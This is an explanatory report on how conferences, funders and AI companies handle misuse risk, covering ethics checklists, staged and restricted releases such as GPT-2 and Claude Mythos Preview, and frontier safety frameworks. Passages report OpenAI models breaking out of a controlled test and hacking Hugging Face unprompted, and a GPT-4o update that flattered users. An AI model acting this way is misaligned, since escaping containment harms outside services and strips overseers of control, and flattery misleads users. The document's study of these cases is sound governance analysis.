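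Some of these reviews were specific about misuse. One reviewer warned that white supremacists could use voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, to harass people. Another recommended removing an example attack from a paper. But only 6% of the reviews suggested removing material, while 67% suggested adding it. About half recommended identifying or discussing a problem more fully, and 27% recommended steps towards reducing the harm, which sometimes meant only discussing possible defences.

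Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions that applied to them. One team promised to replace a dataset that its creators had withdrawn, which would change the experiments and not just the text. However, that change concerned the ethics of data collection. The organisers also checked such promises only in the rare cases when acceptance depended on them.

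Another 215 rejected papers had ethics reviews that are not public. Some of these papers may have been rejected for ethical reasons, so their reviews would show most clearly whether ethics review stops dangerous work. In the public reviews, some reviewers argued against rejecting a paper for a problem that its whole field shared. One wrote that the potential misuse of an image-generation method was not unique to that method, so it should not prevent acceptance. That is fair to the authors, but if every reviewer reasons this way, nobody in the field will ever have to deal with the problem.

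### The EMNLP 2025 checklists

The most extensive recent evidence comes from EMNLP, an ACL conference that published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. The main track accounted for 1,809 of these papers, and the rest were in Findings, a track for papers that reviewers often consider narrower or less thoroughly tested. Jinnath and Zhao used a language model to extract the answers from the forms and found only three errors when they checked 71 papers by hand, so the data are reliable. The main results depend much more on how they coded the answers than on extraction errors.

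| Result for the main track | How Jinnath and Zhao coded it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 53% of authors dismissed potential risks | Apparently, any answer to the risk question except "yes" | It treats "not applicable" as dismissal |
| 44.9% of justifications for "no" answers were poor | Empty, or ten words or fewer | It measures length, not quality |
| 6% of checklists had contradictions, according to the abstract, but 15.5% according to the detailed results | "No" to a main question, then "yes" to a question that depends on it | It can't detect carelessness about the risk question, which depends on no other |

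Only 223 main-track authors, or about 12%, seem to have answered "no", so most of the rest of the 53% presumably chose "not applicable". Even a "no" means only that the paper does not discuss risks, and its authors may still think there are some. The 53% is therefore weak evidence that over half the authors considered the risks and dismissed them.

Some of the 47% who answered "yes" referred readers to a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings, not harm. "Risks" on this checklist also include bias and surveillance, so the share who discussed deliberate misuse was probably much smaller.

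The 44.9% figure covers "no" answers across the whole checklist, including questions on licences and experimental settings. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a short justification can be adequate. One of their own example explanations, "The artifacts are used with their original license", would count as poor because it has only eight words, while a long evasive answer would pass.

Authors who answered "no" to the risk question left the justification blank 17.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the question on reporting their use of AI assistants. General carelessness would have affected both questions, so authors seem to have taken less care over risks in particular.

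The contradictions in the checklists show haste. They were most common in the questions about code, data and models, where 9.5% of main-track papers had at least one. In Findings, 18.1% of papers had a contradiction somewhere on the checklist. Jinnath and Zhao measured how authors filled in the checklist, so their results can't show whether any author changed a project because of a possible harm.

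### Can a paper have no foreseeable risk?

Some researchers who answer "not applicable" may be right. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) studies a way to diagnose how well a trained model will handle new data. The authors write on their NeurIPS checklist that they know of no direct path from this diagnostic to a specific social benefit or harm. The result has no obvious criminal use, and a longer answer would probably add nothing useful.

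Theorists can sometimes find a specific risk in their work. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) warns that people might cite its mathematical bounds to certify a system as reliable instead of testing it on the task at hand. This warning is useful because it tells readers what not to do with the result. The paper also mentions misuse of more capable reasoning models, but describes any path from its work to such misuse as indirect.

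Calling impacts indirect is a weaker excuse for work closer to an application. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026) is about segmentation models, which mark out the objects in an image. It answers "no" to the question about broader impacts because they are indirect and depend on how people deploy the models. But surveillance is an obvious use of such models, and better performance could help with it, so the risk is foreseeable even if it is indirect.

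A reasonable test is whether a paper gives someone a new ability, or makes an existing one cheaper or easier to use. Many theory papers would need only a one-line answer, while a paper that releases a voice cloner would need a full one. The test misses harm that many small advances cause together, but thousands of statements about the general dangers of progress would not prevent that harm either.

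Theoretical papers probably explain only a small part of the EMNLP result, because the conference, Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, focuses on empirical work. Jinnath and Zhao did not separate the answers by topic, so their figures don't show how many of the "not applicable" answers were justified.

### Asking before the work is finished

By the time researchers submit a paper, they have chosen the question, built the system and run the experiments. A funder can ask about harm before any of this is done. In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review, which requires applicants for funding to write a statement about their project's risks to society and how they might reduce them. A panel can ask them to revise the statement before they get the money.

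Michael Bernstein and colleagues describe the process in *ESR* (2021). Survey respondents generally agreed that the panel should be able to refuse funding. Eleven interviewees agreed to varying degrees that it should have this power over especially problematic proposals, but five of them strongly preferred that it work with applicants to improve their plans. One interviewee worried that funders would end up scoring proposals for social good as well as scientific merit. The study's evidence of changes to projects comes from researchers' own accounts in surveys and interviews.

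Researchers who are asked about risks early can still miss important ones if they don't know what to look for. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues' *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to submit a list of risks with a grant application. Most wrote about relatively minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. The applicants who engaged more with larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

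Deng and colleagues designed a Societal Impact Assessment template to give researchers more help. Researchers list the people their work might affect, then consider harm from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and intended use. They judge how likely and how serious each harm is, and plan what to do about the worst ones. In a one-week trial, 15 research interns at a large American technology company spent an average of 81 minutes on the template, and 12 agreed that it had made them more convinced they should consider the harm their work might do.

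One intern, who was developing technology for blind people, had assumed the work could do no harm. After finding unintended consequences while filling in the template, the intern planned to change the system's design. This is the trial's clearest sign that the template could affect research, but Deng and colleagues did not check whether the design changed or compare the interns with a group who had no template.

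Eight of the 15 interns in the trial would not commit to using the template again, and many found it too long. A researcher in reinforcement learning theory finished it in 25 minutes and thought most questions in the main section did not apply. Interns rated the template lower for planning ways to reduce harm than for identifying harm, and some wanted more help judging how likely a harm was.

Software might help researchers identify possible harms faster. Deng and colleagues mention several projects that use generative AI to suggest harms a technology could cause, including one by Pang and others for academic researchers. These suggestions could make a vague worry more specific, but someone still has to decide which harms are likely and act on them. Testing the suggestions alone would not show whether researchers had changed their plans.

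AI can also help researchers avoid thinking about harm. Jinnath and Zhao describe ConfReady, a tool that helps authors draft their checklist answers. As these tools improve, a fluent statement will become weaker evidence that its authors thought about harm.

### Should conferences drop the requirements or strengthen them?

The argument for dropping impact statements is that they take time and may accomplish little. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020. If each statement took an hour to write, together they would have taken about five working years. A typical statement was a short paragraph. The interviews with researchers also suggested that many computer scientists lack the training to predict effects on society.

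Badly designed requirements may do harm. Liu and colleagues suggest that authors who keep writing that the effects of their work are outside their control may come to believe it more strongly. A completed checklist can also reassure readers even when nobody has examined the risk.

Requiring an ethics statement gets authors to write one, but they may not write about harm unless the conference asks about it. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 AI-related papers from NIME, a musical interface conference that requires a statement. NIME's guidelines mention funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare. Of the 50 papers, 49 included a statement, but few statements went much beyond funding and recruitment. At ISMIR, a music technology conference where the statement is optional, only 28% of papers in 2024 had one and 22% discussed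 possible ethical consequences.

Supporters of stronger requirements can reply that an hour is a small part of a project that takes months, and that conferences have hardly tried to reward good answers. Ashurst and colleagues argue that one year with little guidance was too short a test of the 2020 rule. Three quarters of theory papers still included a real attempt at a statement that year, although their authors could have opted out.

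Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum length for justifications, and closer scrutiny from reviewers when a paper does not discuss risks. Barnett and colleagues want a separate page in the paper itself, because readers do not see what authors write in a long checklist. They also want good examples for authors to follow, and suggest making the page due a week before the paper, which might make it less of an afterthought. A minimum length would stop authors from leaving the box empty, but would probably also produce longer boilerplate. Scrutiny from reviewers is more promising because it gives authors a reason to write something they can defend.

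The evidence favours asking less of most papers and much more of a few. A stock sentence is enough for a theorem with no clear path to harm. Authors who release a model, a tool or a working attack should have to explain who could misuse it, how much it would help those people, and what they have done to address the risk. NeurIPS already expects safeguards on high-risk models, so its reviewers could check whether authors have provided them, as well as what the paper says about them.

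Even a strict conference review may come too late, because authors can post a paper, and often its code, online before reviewers see it. A funder or employer can ask about possible harms before there is anything to release, and again halfway through the project, when the researchers know more about what they are building and can still change it.

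## When do developers withhold, delay or restrict their work?

Developers who have made something that people could misuse can still decide how much of it to release, when, and to whom. Restriction makes the most sense when attackers would gain more from a release than defenders would, and when defenders can use the extra time to protect themselves. Developers have had to judge both conditions with little evidence, for example with GPT-2 in 2019 and with Claude Mythos Preview and a set of cryptographic weaknesses in 2026.

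### Between publication and secrecy

Ovadya and Whittlestone divide a release decision into what to release, when to release it and who gets it. A voice-cloning team could publish its paper now, release its code in six months, and give the trained model only to researchers it has vetted.

| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The trained model, to run and alter privately | Nothing, for copies people have already downloaded |
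| Staged release | Weaker versions first, stronger ones later | The later stages |
| Safeguarded public access | Use of the model on the developer's computers, with filters and account checks | The safeguards and each user's access |
| Access for vetted users | Fuller use of the model, for approved people or organisations | Who keeps that access |
| A result without its method | The knowledge that something is possible | Whether and when to publish the method |
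| Secrecy | Nothing | Everything, until the work leaks or somebody repeats it |

A developer can set a release date, review the decision every two months, or wait until another group publishes the same technique. It can consider each access request separately, or give organisations general clearance once they pass an audit. Some companies build the restriction into the product. Lyrebird, an early voice-cloning company, made users speak particular phrases so that a fraudster could not simply upload a recording of somebody else.

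Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe the limits of restricting research. Two harmless-looking papers can combine into a dangerous tool, and a field can reach a dangerous capability through steps that each seem too small to withhold. A group that publishes while others hold back may gain an advantage. Vetting was crude in 2019, when researchers often checked applicants by searching for them online.

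Developers can also slow their work before they have anything to release. Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The Partnership on AI, which brings together AI companies and research groups, tried to make decisions about withholding, delaying or restricting work a normal part of research. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends that researchers discuss the consequences of their work and report its contribution, its purpose and the compute it used, which helps show who could afford to repeat it. It also recommends that research leaders review possible harms earlier and praise researchers who identify them, and that conferences consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate review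 based on risk. None of the six recommendations is a rule for when to withhold a paper. That decision requires a judgement about who would gain more from the paper.

### Who gains more from publication?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for deciding whether to publish research, based on how much publication would help attackers compared with defenders.

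Attackers gain little from a published result if they could have discovered it themselves or learned it from each other. They also gain little if they can't understand it or afford to apply it. Publication therefore helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use the result but not to find it. Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what the developer releases. Code helps less skilled attackers, trained weights help those who can't pay for training, and a scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it.

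The benefit to defenders depends on four questions:

- Would they have learned of the problem anyway?
- How many more people will work on a solution?
- Does an effective solution exist?
- How hard is it to get everyone to adopt it?

Disclosure is usually the better choice for software flaws, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write one within weeks, and automatic updates can install it on millions of machines. Physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. There is hardly any defence against nuclear weapons that disclosure could improve, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

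Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. For example, criminals who clone a chief executive's voice exploit people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which can't be patched. A program might detect the clone, but using it could mean monitoring calls and wrongly flagging ordinary conversations, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, so a paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders could still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic benefits.

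They also tell researchers to disregard the argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This avoids the problem in the voice-cloning example, where every developer could call its own contribution small while fraud kept growing. But a developer can't use this question to work out what its decision will achieve alone. If a competitor releases the same tool next month, withholding it delays its availability by only a month, even if it would be safer for everyone to withhold it.

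### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. The sizes are numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Month | Parameters | What else OpenAI reported or released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Its fears of misuse, as the reason for withholding the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
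| August | 774 million | That it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector, and "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Solaiman and colleagues explain that the staged release of GPT-2 gave OpenAI time to study each version before releasing a larger one, and gave others time to adapt. OpenAI also shared the larger versions with four research organisations, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. One of them, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

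Another partner, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. OpenAI reported in November that the largest version scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI became more inclined to release the largest version because its text was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million version, which was already public.

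Critics objected from the start. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them. It argued that withholding the model stopped independent researchers from studying those risks, while powerful groups could still recreate it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company and challenged the widespread assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

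Students tested the critics' claim by building their own versions of GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released *OpenGPT-2*, a 1.5-billion-parameter copy, before OpenAI released the original, partly to show that others could do the same. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers.

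The copies prove that capable researchers did not need OpenAI's weights, but not that a spammer with no training in machine learning could have managed without them, and that spammer is closer to the Goldilocks zone. The critics were right that defenders needed access, but access did not give them a good defence. OpenAI estimated in August that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The one it released in November caught about 95% of text from the largest version, and its release also helped people learn to evade it. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine articles would flag 50,000 in every million, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

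Little misuse appeared during those nine months, so the delay probably prevented little harm. It did produce useful studies of persuasion and detection, and it only modestly inconvenienced researchers who wanted the full model sooner. According to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), by June 2024 anyone could train a comparable model from scratch for around $20. Willison also quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI during the release, on how hard it is to time a prediction even when the idea behind it is right.

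### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview posed a more specific danger because it could already write working exploits. The defence was also clearer, because maintainers can usually patch a software flaw once they know about it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that could fix such flaws. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, Anthropic tried to give defenders knowledge of flaws while keeping it from attackers who could exploit them but not find them.

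In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but not clearly better at finding them. This supports the restriction, because attackers need exploits, while maintainers can often repair a flaw without one. A general release would therefore have given attackers the model's largest improvement. But if the model was only slightly better at finding flaws, the maintainers inside Glasswing gained less from their head start.

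From June, Anthropic divided its strongest models into Fable, for the public, and the less restricted Mythos, for approved organisations. Most users therefore avoid a delay, since an accountant or novelist rarely asks for anything the safeguards would block. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a similar plan for GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. It would soon release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

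The split relies more on the safeguards than Glasswing did. An outsider may need only a jailbreak to misuse a model that is open to the public, but would first have to get an account if only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic can respond to a jailbreak by improving a filter or closing an account.

Vetting also tends to favour organisations that can easily prove who they are. A large software company has a security team and a legal department to handle an application, but a volunteer who maintains a small code library has neither. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In their open letter, the companies were especially concerned about critical infrastructure such as hospitals and water treatment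 plants. Many of these places would need someone else to find and repair flaws in their systems, even if they had access to the model.

### Three ways to disclose a cryptographic weakness

In 2026, Anthropic's models found several weaknesses in cryptographic methods, which use mathematics to keep data private and to prove who sent it. The company disclosed the weaknesses differently depending on who relied on the affected methods.

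| Finding | Danger to systems in use | What Anthropic made public |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK and a reduced form of AES, July | None at the time | Both findings in detail |
| Quantum attack on newer encryption standards, November | None in practice | Full papers, two weeks after sharing drafts |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, December | Not immediate, according to the companies | That the weaknesses exist, but not the algorithms or methods |

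Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) covers the July findings on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The researchers attacked a deliberately shortened version of AES. Publishing was an easy decision because the findings affected no system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had to replace anything, so the defence took very little effort.

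The November papers were about two American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, then published them on 30 November so that others could check the work. A review group of 21 cryptographers calculated that breaking the encryption in use would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. Publishing the papers carried little immediate risk because the attack was so far from practical.

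The third disclosure was much more guarded. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries and the names of the algorithms. They also restricted access to the findings and began strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help people develop such attacks.

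Governments had already made part of the news public. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. One of the agencies, the National Security Agency, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

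Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports withholding the method. A flaw in the mathematics can't be patched like a programming mistake, so organisations have to replace the affected cryptography, which is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected this to take several years for their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. An attacker could use the method immediately, whereas most defenders would move to the new standards with or without it.

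Withholding the algorithms' names is harder to justify. An organisation with thousands of systems would benefit from knowing which to replace first. But attackers would also learn where to look, and a skilled team that knows a weakness exists may need little more to find it.

The secrecy caused other problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes an "information vacuum" in which people speculated that common encryption was already broken and that banks had only days or weeks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The Financial Times still managed to report one detail, that the research did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*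 (2026). Ovadya and Whittlestone had warned in 2019 that restricting research could cause public confusion or panic by making advances seem more threatening than they are.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution in disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports giving defenders time but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The December findings support her argument, since two companies made such discoveries separately within months. A third group may soon make them too, which limits what secrecy can achieve.

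### What openness offers

Openness lets outsiders check claims, though some are easier to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that for HAWK, researchers could share code and let anyone watch it recover secret keys from a weaker version within hours. The AES result is harder to check because it only speeds up an attack. A computer can verify a proof of it, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what it seems to mean. The public has neither code nor a proof for the December weaknesses, so it has to trust the companies and the governments they informed. A panel of independent cryptographers could examine such work in confidence, which would provide some of the benefits of openness without giving attackers the method.

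Openness also allows more people to work on defence. With open weights, a software maintainer can adapt a model to a particular task and run it on private code without applying for access. A criminal can do the same and remove the safeguards, and open-weight models already comply with harmful requests more often than the leading closed ones. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on the use. Thousands of extra defenders may find and fix many software flaws, but they can do much less against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a patch.

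Restriction also gives a few groups disproportionate control over how AI develops, which Ovadya and Whittlestone count among its main risks. In December, two companies and the US government decided what banks, hospitals and other governments would know about the security of their own data. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest that outside bodies could manage standard release practices, so that access would not depend on one company's judgement. This could make the choice of recipients fairer, though many people would still go without access.

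### What is a delay worth?

Because nobody can recall published weights, waiting can be valuable even when the expected benefits of immediate release outweigh the harms. Consider a model with a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 20 units and a 10% chance of causing a net harm of 100. Immediate release has an expected value of

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

If the developer waits six months, it loses 4 units of the benefit but can test for the harm and cancel the release if it finds any. When the tests catch a share *q* of harmful cases, waiting has an expected value of

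0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 100 × (1 − *q*) = 4.4 + 10*q*

Perfect tests would bring this to 14.4, well above 8. But if the tests catch less than 36% of harmful cases, immediate release is better, because the delay loses more than the tests save. Catching harmful cases can be difficult. OpenAI learned from its partners while it delayed GPT-2, but it could not tell from quiet forums what people would do once text generators became easier to use.

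The other use of a delay is to strengthen defences, and how much time there is for this depends on how soon others catch up. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the gap in October at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

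If a gap of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would reach its level in October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If other closed models took that long to catch up, and open-weight models were another six or seven months behind them, the defenders' head start would last until about the middle of 2027. Both dates are rough, because a model can match another's benchmark scores without being as useful in a real attack.

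Defenders benefit only from the repairs they finish during a delay. If maintainers could fix 5% of a backlog of flaws each month, a three-month delay would let them fix 15% of it, and a thirteen-month delay 65%. Doubling the speed of repair would help as much as doubling the delay, and faster repair would keep helping after open-weight models caught up.

Replacing cryptography takes longer than most software fixes. Unreleased models found the December weaknesses, so open-weight models may need more than three to seven months to find them, and other developers with strong private models may need less. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems within about seven months of their announcement. A bank that still expects its replacement to take several years would need the method to stay secret much longer than any of these estimates suggests it will.

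## What makes a company act on the risks it finds?

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has to give something up to deal with it, usually time, computing power or customers. Its published rules, employees who object, outsiders who see the evidence, and the law can all push it to do so. Since 2025, companies have made real sacrifices after such findings, but their own executives have mostly decided how much to give up.

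### From a threshold to a decision

Companies make most of their promises about dangerous capabilities in frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that these policies share, such as conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the parts fit together. For biological and chemical weapons, it works like this:

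1. OpenAI sets a capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
2. Before release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and compare the scores with levels chosen in advance. If the result is unclear, they can add expert red teaming or laboratory studies.
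3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff choose safeguards and report how well each one works and how much risk remains.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends whether to release the model. The company's top leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
5. There is an exception for rivals. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

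The threshold's fixed date closes the loophole from the voice-cloning example, where every company could call its own contribution small. But the advisory group also considers other companies' models when it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the loophole can reopen there.

The "Critical" level, above "High", covers abilities that create a new kind of threat. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

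### How three companies' rules differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took its current form in July 2026. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 thresholds when it rated a model in September 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse with its own threshold | Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
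| Who approves a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies, after reviewing a written safety argument |
| What rivals' conduct can change | Whether Anthropic follows its own recommendations for the industry | How strict OpenAI's safeguards must be | How far the company follows security levels it recommends to the whole field |

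The most surprising gap is that Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, even though its models have alarmed people mainly by their hacking. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, though no threshold in the policy required this, so a company's framework doesn't predict everything it will do. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, leaving election manipulation to its usage rules and investigators, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation.

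None of the three gives an outsider a veto. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a report on the risks and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. The company needs explicit approval from the board and the trust only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous too.

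### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model only if it was well short of the danger thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. This rule applied regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 because it no longer thought one company could keep such a promise safely. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. The revised policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that at the highest danger level even a company's chief executive should be unable to get round the rules on misuse,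 but does not promise to meet that standard by itself.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else. The second is when there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have their risks under control, and Anthropic has to match them. Neither promise covers a model that gives someone a great deal of help making a biological weapon but can't speed up AI research to that degree. For such a model, Anthropic says it will keep or improve its existing protections.

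Critics could object that the revision dropped a demanding promise before Anthropic had given up much to keep it. The company concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The timing also looks bad. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that on 10 February it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The rewrite came two weeks later, though Anthropic must have been preparing a document of that size for longer.

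One argument for the change is that a company that has made a promise too burdensome to keep may be tempted to decide that its models fall short of the threshold, and a more modest promise removes that temptation. Anthropic must also now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and tell readers where it has removed material. If the removals leave readers unable to judge the risk of a model that can automate AI research, an outside reviewer must see the full report. Outsiders now get more information but have less reason to expect that Anthropic will stop. In April it added a reminder that it may pause whenever it sees fit, though it was already free to do so.

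### Two findings that cost something

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3. Its policy required them because the company could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, although it had not established that the model could. The protections included classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous biology and chemistry, and tighter security against theft of the model. In tests Anthropic had published in January, classifiers of this kind increased the computation needed to run a model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

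Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. The company reasoned that the main danger was a jailbreak that opened the model to large numbers of people, and that the few employees able to steal it hardly changed the risk. That is plausible, but it is uncomfortable that a company can decide, a week before a requirement takes effect, whom it must defend against.

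OpenAI's case in August 2026 was larger, and news coverage combined two separate events. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Nobody had told the models to do this, so it was not misuse. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a new model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

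OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In the August post, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the rating as reasons for slowing down, but in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. The rating's clearest effects were therefore the stoppages and delays to Astra.

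The company restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. The same day, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

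So a dangerous finding did slow a leading company down, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI kept to its framework. The 2025 text requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model got that far, but Astra came first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the planned rewrite on 18 August, when some Astra training was already running under the new controls. OpenAI then had to define the standard while holding back a finished product, and took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to "sufficient".

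### Warnings that did not stop a launch

Cases in which a company overrode a warning are harder to find, because they become public only if the company admits them or an employee discloses them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. Other test results were good, and users who tried the update liked it. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days and acknowledged that releasing it had been the wrong decision. Although the harm in this case was not misuse, a company faces the same choice when testers' concerns about misuse conflict with good test results.

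In a case closer to misuse, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that the company's image generator would produce violent and sexualised pictures. He urged Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards, but the company kept it available. After Jones wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2024 and the press reported his findings, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had used.

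A company can also weaken the people who warn it about risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because a company may move a team's members to other departments and describe the team as either disbanded or still in place.

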